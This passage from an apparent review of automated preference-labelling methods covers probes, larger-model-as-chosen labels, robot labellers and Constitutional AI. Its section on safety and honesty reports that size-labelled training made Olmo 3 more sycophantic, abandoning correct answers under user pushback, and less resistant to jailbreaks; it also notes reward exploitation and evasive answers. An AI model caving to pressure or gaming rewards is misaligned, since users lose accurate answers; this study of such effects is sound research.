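3. Fit a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Train it to output 1 for chosen answers and 0 for rejected ones.
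4. Score both answers in each of about 50,000 unlabelled pairs and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. The probe never abstains.
5. Train the model on these labels with DPO or a similar method.

The probe matched 58–62% of the labels on HH-RLHF, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 75–80% on Nectar, another AI-labelled dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the HH-RLHF figure is close to the ceiling because human annotators agree on only about 63% of those pairs, but a perfect labeller can match the recorded labels more often than two error-prone annotators match each other. If both annotators err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63), so a perfect labeller would match about 75% of the labels. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a linear probe trained on 32,000 HH-RLHF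 pairs reached 61.5%, and a small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, which is above the human agreement rate.

Galatolo and Beloucif trained one version of each model directly on 500 human-labelled HH-RLHF pairs and another on the whole set, labelled by a probe trained on the same 500. Under DPO, an AI judge preferred the probe version for four of five models, by 47.0% to 28.6% for the largest but by only 38.0% to 37.6% for another. Direct training overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The 50,000 probe labels were therefore about as effective as perhaps two to five times the original number of human labels, a useful gain but far smaller than the hundredfold increase in the number of labels.

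Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, learn a reward from a small set of labelled pairs, then use a threshold on that reward to mark unpaired answers as good or bad. With 1% of UltraFeedback's labels, their method beat others that had 10%. These are AI labels, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well with so few human labels.

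### DPO and IPO on probe labels

How much a wrong label matters depends on the training method. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a pair with one label has a recorded win rate of 100%, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap. DPO therefore keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however strong the penalty β for leaving the starting model. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target:

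loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The target for h is 5 when β is 0.1, as in the probe experiments, so the goal of training is to multiply the odds by about 148 and no more.

Galatolo and Beloucif compared models trained on probe labels with models trained on all 50,000 original labels and models trained on 50,000 random labels. The table counts the combinations of five models and three datasets in which the AI judge gave the probe version more wins than losses.

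| Training method | Probe labels beat original labels | Probe labels beat random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The DPO results make sense, since probe labels do worse than the original labels and better than random ones. Galatolo and Beloucif read the IPO results as evidence that IPO tolerates noisy labels, but that is hard to accept when models trained on probe labels usually lost to models trained on random labels. Random labels set a target of 5 for half the pairs and −5 for the other half, so on average IPO should leave the model close to where it started. If it did, IPO training on probe labels usually made the model worse than hardly training it at all, and training on the original labels often made it worse still. A poorly chosen learning rate could produce this pattern, in which case the results would be weak evidence about the quality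 of the labels.

A small human evaluation was inconclusive. Four annotators compared 250 pairs of answers across three combinations of model and method. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with IPO, they preferred the probe version to the original-label version by 76.2% to 19.0%, and to the random-label version by 52.6% to 26.3%. For the same model trained with DPO, they preferred the original-label version to the probe version by 65.1% to 20.9%, and the probe and random-label versions tied.

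Galatolo and Beloucif write that the human and AI verdicts point the same way in all six comparisons, but in their figures the AI judge favoured the opposite side from the humans in both IPO comparisons, by 44.8% to 34.4% and by 53.8% to 28.2%. The samples also look tiny, since the 76.2% result, with 4.8% ties, fits 16 wins, one tie and four losses.

### What each method can see

Kirin tested a rule and a linear probe on the same 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs. The rule, which picked the longer reply, was right 51.8% of the time and the probe 61.5%, so the probe must pick up something besides length. It is unclear what, because a developer can't read the probe's two thousand weights as they could a written rule. Length may still play a part. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs of similar length. They suggest that these pairs are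 the most subjective, but a probe that relied partly on length would also fail on them.

Probes are also easy to test badly. Kirin first reported 95.2% accuracy for a more elaborate probe of the same activations, then withdrew the claim because the test had always put the preferred reply first and the probe had learned to favour whichever came first.

Writing more rules would help only up to a point. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted votes, prizes and editorial decisions on 42 tasks, using programs, written criteria applied by an AI model, and models trained directly on the texts. They measured AUC, the chance that a method scores a random preferred text above a random rejected one. For stories on Reddit, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected limit was 0.668. A model trained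 on the texts reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers removed the effect of irrelevant features. Checking facts would have fixed the Nebraska error, but it isn't enough either. Programs that checked whether mathematics answers were correct barely predicted which answers askers accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria such as a brief, clear argument reached about 0.65.

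A probe can only detect what its model represents. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found that chosen and rejected answers were distinct in a model's activations before preference training but much less so afterwards. A probe on a finished chatbot could therefore miss the preferences of the groups it is meant to serve. They trained probes on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24. In six of eight settings, the resulting model wrote answers closer to those the group had chosen than a model trained on all the group's labels did. Closeness was measured by text similarity, which is only a rough proxy for preference.

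### Why rules match AI labels better

Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest that human judgments are too complex for simple rules to capture. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. AI judges picked the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people about half the time. If AI judges respond more to surface features than people do, rules that count such features will match AI judgments better than human ones.

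Random error in the human labels probably explains part of the gap. If HH-RLHF labels are right about 75% of the time, as the 63% agreement suggests, rules that matched 64% of error-free labels would match only 57% of the recorded ones, which accounts for more than half of the drop from 64% to 53%. Label error would also help explain why a 14-billion-parameter AI judge in Galatolo and Beloucif's tests matched 90% of Nectar's labels and 71% of UltraFeedback's, but only 47% of HH-RLHF's.

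But the type of labeller can't be the whole explanation, because the rules did best on MT-Bench, which people labelled. Its answers come from six models of very different strength, and if the stronger models also write longer answers, a length rule will often pick the better answer by accident. The rules' accuracy also differed between the two versions of UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings for both. Changing how those ratings were converted into preferences raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.5%.

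## Assuming the larger model's answer is better

A developer can label answers by which model wrote them, which takes even less work than using rules or probes because the answers don't have to be examined. The developer gives the same prompt to a large language model and a small one, and always marks the large model's answer as chosen. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a 3B model has three billion of them. Larger models tend to write better answers than smaller ones of the same family, but only on average, so the label for any given pair can be wrong.

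### A rule of thumb from 2023

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to train an assistant without human comparisons or ChatGPT's outputs. Askell and colleagues had observed that people somewhat prefer the answers of larger models and of models with longer prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore gave LLaMA models with 7B, 13B and 30B parameters one to five example conversations to imitate, then ranked the models' answers by model size and by the number and quality of the examples.

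The resulting labels needed a lot of cleaning. The researchers dropped answers containing phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs whose chosen answer was both short and shorter than its rival. They then dropped every pair whose ranking disagreed with a second reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs, about 13,000, matched 65.2% of the human labels in one helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. Without the phrase and length filter, the figure was 55.5%, lower than the 59.4% achieved by always picking the longer answer. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange votes reached 63.7%, so the ranking added little beyond the votes used to filter it.

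Model size also mattered less than the prompt. When GPT-4 compared each model with a fixed baseline, the 7B model with carefully written examples in its prompt won 52 of 160 comparisons, and the 30B model with ordinary examples won 39.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dropped the filters and proposed a reason why the rule might work without them. They argue that preference training depends mainly on the gap in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta, and much less on how good either answer is. Let μ(x, y) be the utility of answer y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with the chosen answer higher in utility than the rejected one, that meet two conditions for the model M in training:

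1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen answer is no better than what M can already produce, so training M to imitate it does harm or at best nothing.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair still improves M beyond the level of the chosen answer.

To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9. The researchers then trained it on answers with only two or three.

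| Training | Average bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer answers with 3 over answers with 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer answers with 2 over answers with 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 over another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model down towards three. Preference training with DPO pushed it far beyond anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into its own heading.

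A simplified reward shows why. Suppose the reward rises by w for each heading. If the chosen answer has three headings and the rejected one has two, the reward gap is w and the loss is −ln σ(w), which keeps falling as w grows. The labels favor more headings but don't indicate how many are enough, and an answer with 80 headings scores 77w more than the chosen answer. If the direction the labels favor is right, a model can become better than its examples. The heading experiment succeeded by its own definition of utility, but it also produced unreadable answers.

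The effect was much weaker for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B model, and the 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

### Matching Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its preference data starts from 271,000 prompts. Several strong models, some with 70B parameters or more, answer them, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The scoring costs roughly $10,000.

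Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, except for some duplicates, and the same partly trained 8B model. They took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This removed the scoring step and cut the computation for writing answers to about 6% of the original. The trained model's average on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the Tülu 3 data. Both teams kept the best of several training runs, so the 0.4-point lead means little, but matching Tülu 3 with data that took so much less computation to produce is impressive.

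It is less clear that the chosen answers were weak. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average as the untrained 8B model (57.5), but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the 8B model scored 31.2. Training raised the 8B model's MATH score to 42.6, which could partly reflect learning from a model that is better at math. Pairing Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B is a cleaner test because the 1.5B model averaged only 45.8. Training on those pairs still raised the 8B model's average from 57.2 to 59.3.

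Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. Replacing about a fifth of the labels made little difference overall. The size labels did better on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged test of chat answers that corrects for length, which Geng and colleagues name as the one exception. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and they suspect that GPT-4o favoured long answers when labelling and that the benchmark penalised the model for the extra length.

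But scores also differed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The score was 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 with the size labels. This is a single comparison, but a gap in that direction would make sense, because a judge that reads the answers can sometimes reject a falsehood from the larger model, while the size rule always prefers the larger model's answer.

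Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the two models' answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the 8B model worse. The researchers suggest that when both answers are far better than the 8B model's own, making the rejected one less likely discourages good behaviour.

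### Why two weak teachers can improve a student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a list of weights. Each question is a list of random numbers, and the model answers yes if their weighted sum is positive. A set of weights called θ* always gives the right answer. Any other model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, and 90° gives 50%.

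A student then trains on pairs in which a stronger teacher's answer is chosen and a weaker teacher's is rejected. If the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. Averaged over all questions, the student's weights move in the direction

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher. The stronger teacher is closer in angle to θ*, so the difference always has some component towards θ*, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The remainder comes from the teachers' errors. With thousands of weights, a random error is almost at right angles to the student's own errors and so rarely makes them worse. For a student that is 80% accurate, teachers at 70% and 60%, and more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student.

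The improvement may be tiny. If the three models' errors are completely unrelated, stopping training at the best point in this example raises the student from 80% to 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, below both teachers, because the teachers' errors eventually outweigh the useful component. The proof shows why weak pairs can help, but it does not explain gains as large as those on Tülu 3.

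It also treats the teachers' errors as random. Real models from one family share many errors, and shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If the larger model makes an error more often than the smaller one, that error does not cancel, and training moves the student towards it.

### What the reward learns from size labels

If the same two models write every pair, the reward that best explains the labels has a simple form:

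r(y) = ln(p_large(y) / p_small(y))

Here p_large and p_small are the probabilities that each model would write answer y. The reward measures how characteristic an answer is of the larger model, so quality counts only where it distinguishes the two models. Even a small difference in probability can have a large effect. Suppose the larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to write one answer, and both are equally likely to write another. With β at 0.1, training favours the first answer over the second by a factor of about 1,000.

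Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what this means for irrelevant features. If the larger model shows a feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

If 70% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's had bullet points, a reward that checked only for bullet points would agree with the labels 70% of the time. More data from the same two models would not change this.

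The features in real pairs were often stronger than that. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a dataset that drew on many models and used an AI judge, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. Answers from two OLMo 2 models were almost the same length, but on mathematics questions a classifier that saw only formatting could still tell them apart with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair of models, the AUC reached 1.00.

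*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels that prefer the larger model's answer against known answers for seven pairs of models. In about four-fifths of cases, both models were right or both were wrong, so the label reflected something other than correctness. When only one was right, it was the larger model 84.5–89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

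Curci and colleagues also found worse results from training than Geng and colleagues had. They trained six small models on the judge-labelled dataset, and all six improved on average. When Qwen3 4B and 0.6B rewrote the answers and the 4B model's answer was labelled as better, three of the six models got worse and the others stayed level or improved much less. A 1B OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks with the judge-labelled data, but lost an average of 0.1 points with size-labelled data from several model pairings.

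This comparison changes both the labeller and the number of models writing answers. To separate the two, the researchers drew answers from nine models without using a judge. They ranked the models by benchmark scores rather than size, because Gemma 2 2B outperformed the larger Qwen1.5 4B. Three of the four trained models did better than when trained on answers from a single pair of models, but not as well as with the judge's labels. Variety probably helped, but the biggest gains were on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions that was also used in the ranking, so better model selection may explain some of the improvement.

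It is unclear why the two teams' results differ. They trained different models on different prompts, and answer length may also have played a part. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), probably because the 1.5B model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that had been cut off.

### Olmo 3

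The Allen Institute for AI adopted size labels for its next generation of open models, described in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). According to the report, training the reasoning model to imitate Qwen3 32B's worked reasoning had begun to make it worse. The developers used Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen half of preference pairs and Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the rejected half, for 200,000 prompts. They also cite SmolLM3, another open model, as a precedent for pairing stronger and weaker reasoning models.

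For the 32B reasoning model, this stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. The IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6, but later reinforcement learning raised it above 83.9. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis holds for reasoning. It used a 7B model's solutions as the chosen responses and a 3B model's as the rejected ones, and found that simply imitating the 7B solutions lowered performance.

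*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference data for the chat version of Olmo 3 into 125,000 size-labelled pairs, 125,000 pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The developers describe the size labels and the judge's labels as complementary, and they took extra steps to keep answers short. For the 7B chat model, preference training raised the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3. These gains come from training on the whole mixture, so the contribution of the size labels cannot be determined from them.

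### When the larger model is less safe or less honest

Model size is a poor guide to which answer is better when the behaviour being judged does not improve with size. Geng and colleagues measured how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering an unsafe request. The 8B model scored 90.1 before preference training.

| Pair used for training | Larger model's resistance | Smaller model's resistance | 8B model's resistance afterwards |
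|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |

The pair that had given the best benchmark average reduced jailbreak resistance the most, and it was the only pair whose larger model was easier to jailbreak than its smaller one. The larger model's weakness can't be the full explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pair, whose larger model was safer, and fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets shared, were partly responsible.

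The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Averaged over eleven ways of objecting, the rate for Olmo 3's 7B chat model rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. This increase is hard to see in the benchmark results published with Olmo 3, which include no separate test of sycophancy and show the overall safety score rising only from 89.5 to 89.9.

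Qwen3 32B, the source of the chosen answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on the size-labelled pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels and left the answers unchanged, the rate was 0.6%. Yang and colleagues had found that preference training is often not the main source of sycophancy, but in this case the direction of the labels clearly made the difference. (Reversed labels are no remedy, since they would also reward the small model's mistakes. And the test counts only correct answers abandoned, so a model that never accepted a correction would score perfectly.)

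The same pattern held when Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model on pairs from three model families. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full mixture. Tülu 3's official model became slightly less sycophantic during preference training on judge-labelled data. When the researchers retrained it on size-labelled answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

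Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 conversations in Olmo 3's preference set had a user correcting a fact, and none contained sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, which suggests that the signal is spread across many ordinary answers. A developer could instead test the two models for sycophancy, or any other behaviour of concern, before using them to write the pairs. In this case, that test would have shown the 22.5-fold difference.

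## Scripted and vision-model labellers in robotics and simulated control

Researchers can measure how far labels stray from what people want more easily with simulated robots than with chatbots. A simulated task usually comes with a formula for success, such as how fast a robot walks or how close a drawer is to fully open. Researchers can hide this true reward from the learner, label pairs by any method, and then measure how often the labels favour the behaviour with the higher true reward and how much true reward the trained policy earns. These measurements test validity directly, as long as the formula captures what people want from the task.

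### The scripted labeller

A script can also use the hidden formula to label preferences. It adds up the true reward over each of two short clips of behaviour and marks the clip with the higher total as better. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *B-Pref* that such a labeller is too perfect to stand in for a person, and wrote versions that depart from it in five human-like ways.

| Departure | What the script does |
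|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so close pairs often go the wrong way |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its labels |
| Short memory | Shrinks each reward by a factor of 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip, so one ten steps back counts 35% |
| Skip | Gives no label if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie | Records a 50–50 preference if the totals are close |

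The experiments tested each departure from perfect labelling separately on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Two leading methods learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with noisy choices or mistakes, because their fixed budget allowed no extra labels to offset random errors. Skips and ties were harmless, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they worked better than perfect labels. Ties probably helped because a forced choice hides how close two clips are.

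Only the short-memory script makes a systematic error. None of the scripts favours graceful movement, as a person might, so a method can do well on B-Pref and still be vulnerable to that kind of bias. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripts with real people and found that some methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones on easy walking tasks. It warns that tests using scripts alone can mislead.

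### Scripts in 2026, and one test with people

Researchers still rely on scripted labellers. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) group users with similar preferences and train one reward model per group, with devices such as exoskeletons in mind. All 30 users are scripts that weigh three traits, including postural stability and energy efficiency, and call a clip good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. The researchers added B-Pref's errors, which changed 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another, and the method still worked better for the users than competing methods. But these users differ only in how they weigh the same three traits, and real users may care about something else. Kim and colleagues leave real preferences to future work.

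Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested both scripted and human labels. They tried to learn a reward from only 68 comparisons by picking the most informative pairs. With a script that mislabelled roughly 5–15% of pairs, three of the five methods they compared learned clearly faster from picked pairs than from random ones. Their own method learned well either way. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method predicted the labels well and none benefited from picking its pairs.

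Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd workers had conflicting preferences, which a method designed for a single person cannot represent. That is plausible, but the workers may also have been careless or judged the clips by something other than the coded reward. Testing the methods on one worker at a time would help separate these explanations.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A scripted labeller needs the true reward, so it can't be used on a new task that lacks one. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, replaces the script with a vision-language model. It shows the model pairs of images from the robot's experience, along with a short description of the goal. The model describes and compares the images, and a second query turns its answer into a label. The robot trains on a reward learned from these labels, and the cycle repeats with new images.

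Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, simplified the labelling to a single prompt. In response, the model lists what the two images share, describes how they differ with respect to the goal, and ends with "the answer is" followed by 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no preference. Pairs marked −1 do not count in training. Müller and Kudenko used two small open models, Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL, and checked their labels against the true state of the simulator. For each task, they tested every pair of 100 images from expert runs in both orders.

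| Task | Model | Label accuracy | Share of labels for the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Stove burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |

Ovis2's habit of choosing the second image does less damage than its accuracy suggests. That accuracy is close to the 49.5% it would score by always choosing the second image, but if the order of the images is random, the habit favours each image equally often and mostly cancels out. The useful information is in the cases where Ovis2 chose the first image. Going by the published counts, those choices were right about nine times in ten for the window, three times in four for the button, and only about one time in three for the drawer.

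A developer could therefore ask about each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs that get the same answer both times. For the window, this would discard almost nine-tenths of the pairs, but the remaining labels would be about 90% accurate. For the drawer, most of the remaining labels would be wrong. Ovis2 seems to have misread the drawer images consistently, which a developer could detect only by checking the labels against the true reward.

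### Limiting the damage from wrong labels

RL-VLM-F uses the learned reward directly, so a robot can learn to exploit its errors. Müller and Kudenko use it only as a hint about progress. They convert the learned score for each state s into a potential Φ(s) between 0 and 0.9, and when the robot moves from s to s′ they add this to the true reward for finishing the task:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. A robot that half-opens a drawer gains a bonus but loses about the same amount if it closes the drawer again, so it can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Bad labels can therefore slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best.

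With five training runs per task, this method learned faster than training on the true success signal alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the drawer and door. The researchers also gave RL-VLM-F the true success signal to make the comparison fair. It did about as well on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch. The burner labels were far more accurate than the window labels, so label accuracy doesn't explain this pattern, and some errors evidently do more harm than others.

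In another test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision model with a script of fixed accuracy. Learning sped up noticeably once 60% of the labels were right. Even when every label was wrong, the robot started slowly but ended up ahead of one trained without labels, perhaps because the wrong labels made it explore more. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that its labels were accurate.

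Müller and Kudenko also tried a loss that should tolerate noise. If p is the probability that the reward model gives the labelled winner, the usual loss is −ln p and the alternative, mean absolute error, is 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 1 − p under the usual loss and p(1 − p) under the alternative. When p is 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099, so a label that strongly conflicts with the reward model's prediction has almost no effect under the alternative. The two losses performed about equally well on the four tasks. They think this is because the errors came largely from the bias towards the second image, which cancels out anyway.

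### Traffic lights with two goals

In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 nano to label the behaviour of traffic lights at a simulated junction. A template turned the simulator's state into text, including queue lengths, the number of vehicles that had passed and the carbon they emitted. The prompt named the objectives and an overall goal of cutting emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. The model assessed two scenes separately, compared them, and answered 1 or 2 to choose a scene, or 0 for "not sure" or no difference.

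The researchers dropped the pairs marked 0, which made up 44% of about 20,000 labels per run. They had chosen pairs on which three reward models disagreed, so many were probably close in quality. Dropping the pairs marked 0 avoids training on guesses, but B-Pref's results suggest that recording real ties as 50–50 might be more useful. The prompt would first have to separate ties from uncertainty.

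The trained traffic lights let through about as many vehicles as lights trained on the best of nine hand-weighted rewards, but the vehicles emitted around 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60. The paper reports a labelling cost of 10 to 20 cents per run, for one to two million tokens. That token count allows only 50–100 tokens per label, fewer than one scene description needs, so the real cost was probably several times higher, though still small.

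Zhao and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels were, and it's not obvious how they could. The simulator measures flow and emissions exactly, but the instruction doesn't specify how much flow to give up for a given cut in emissions. In a second experiment, they prompted the model to give priority to north–south traffic because of buses, and that direction's share of the flow rose from about half to 58%. When they mentioned emergency vehicles in the prompt and told the model to ensure high flow, the share reached 77%. The labels clearly respond to wording, but there is no true reward for judging whether a 58% share gives buses the right amount of priority.

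### Counting in a grid world

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid-world task in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns one point for every step it spends on a goal square, so the question of which path is better has an exact answer. The main experiments use synthetic labels, but in a pilot study the researchers gave language models two lists of visited squares and asked which was better. The prompt included the scoring rule and instructions for cases where one or both agents missed the goal.

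Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled poorly, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 pairs correctly. In the sample response Dong and colleagues print, the model writes a few lines of Python to count the visits and finds 68 in one list and 71 in the other. The researchers credit the use of tools, but they also changed the model, so the test does not separate the effects of the two changes.

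Getting all 100 labels right is a good result, but it mostly shows that the model can follow a rule. The prompt stated the true reward in words, and the model turned it back into code, in effect writing its own scripted labeller. That could save a programmer some time, but it doesn't show that the model could judge behaviour without being given the rule.

### A real robot folding towels

Folding real towels provides no hidden reward from which to compute labels. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people watched recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels and marked whether it was making progress, going backwards or standing still. A reward model learned from these labels and then labelled further recordings, which makes this a case of partial labelling. The robot learned by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that the reward model scored as progress.

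The paper reports that one person labels 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, while the automatic labeller handles more than 400,000. It describes this as a speed-up of more than 133 times over human baselines, but these figures give a speed-up of 1,600 times, or 4,000 times over an older human method that manages 100 samples. The figure of 133 matches the comparison with Qwen3-VL, which labels about 3,000 samples in the same table. In a separate speed test, the labeller was only 13.7 times faster than Qwen3-VL.

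The most likely explanation is that the table mixes units. The automatic labeller's 400,000 per shift is about 14 per second, which matches its measured speed for single predictions, each covering roughly a second of video. People took almost two minutes per sample, which makes sense for a whole recording but not for one second of video. The recordings average 74 seconds, so 400,000 predictions would cover around 5,400 of them. If the table does mix units, the automatic labeller is about 22 times as fast as a person.

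Mao and colleagues' trained robot folded a towel and put it in a box within two minutes in 99.4% of trials, compared with 62.1% for plain imitation and 78.5% for an earlier reward model based on stages of the task. Switching from that earlier model to the new labels and reward model raised success to 92.3%, and a new way of weighting the actions raised it to 99.4%. They did not compare human labels alone with human and automatic labels together, so the contribution of the automatic labels is unclear.

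### Tasks with no known true reward

Failures in simulation probably carry over to other tasks better than successes do. There is little reason to expect a method that fails when a script reverses one label in ten to cope with real people. But success with a script shows only that the method can recover a reward someone has already written down, and Zhou and Biyik's results with crowd workers show that this can guarantee little. Tasks with a known reward also tend to measure success by a distance or a count, which may make them unusually easy to label.

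The coded reward can be wrong too. On the button task, Müller and Kudenko's method outperformed a detailed hand-designed reward, and they say such rewards can lead to worse policies. They could measure this because they had a simpler signal of whether the robot had pressed the button, which also protected their robots from bad labels. A chatbot that gives personal advice has no comparable signal, so its position is closer to that of RL-VLM-F, which did poorly on three of five tasks even with the success signal added.

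The towel robot shows that a task does not need a reward formula if people can check the result. Mao and colleagues did not have to trust their labels, because anyone could see whether the towel was folded and in the box. For advice or conversation, the closest equivalent is asking people what they think of the answer, which brings back the errors in human labels.

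## Labels from an AI judge applying a constitution

Whether a chatbot handled a dangerous request well is a matter of judgment. Developers can automate that judgment by writing a description of good behaviour, called a constitution, and having an AI judge decide which of two answers fits it better. People write the principles, but the judge decides how they apply to each of many thousands of pairs.

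### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They also argued that people can read a short list of principles but can't work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels.

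The result was partial labelling, divided by subject. People labelled 135,296 pairs for helpfulness, and an AI judge labelled 182,831 pairs, or 57% of the total, for harmlessness. A single reward model learned from both sets of labels. No principle specified how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness, so the balance depended on how the two sets happened to combine.

Before any labelling, the researchers had a helpful assistant answer prompts designed to elicit harm, criticise its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrite them. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. A model trained to imitate the rewrites then supplied the answers for labelling, which worked as follows:

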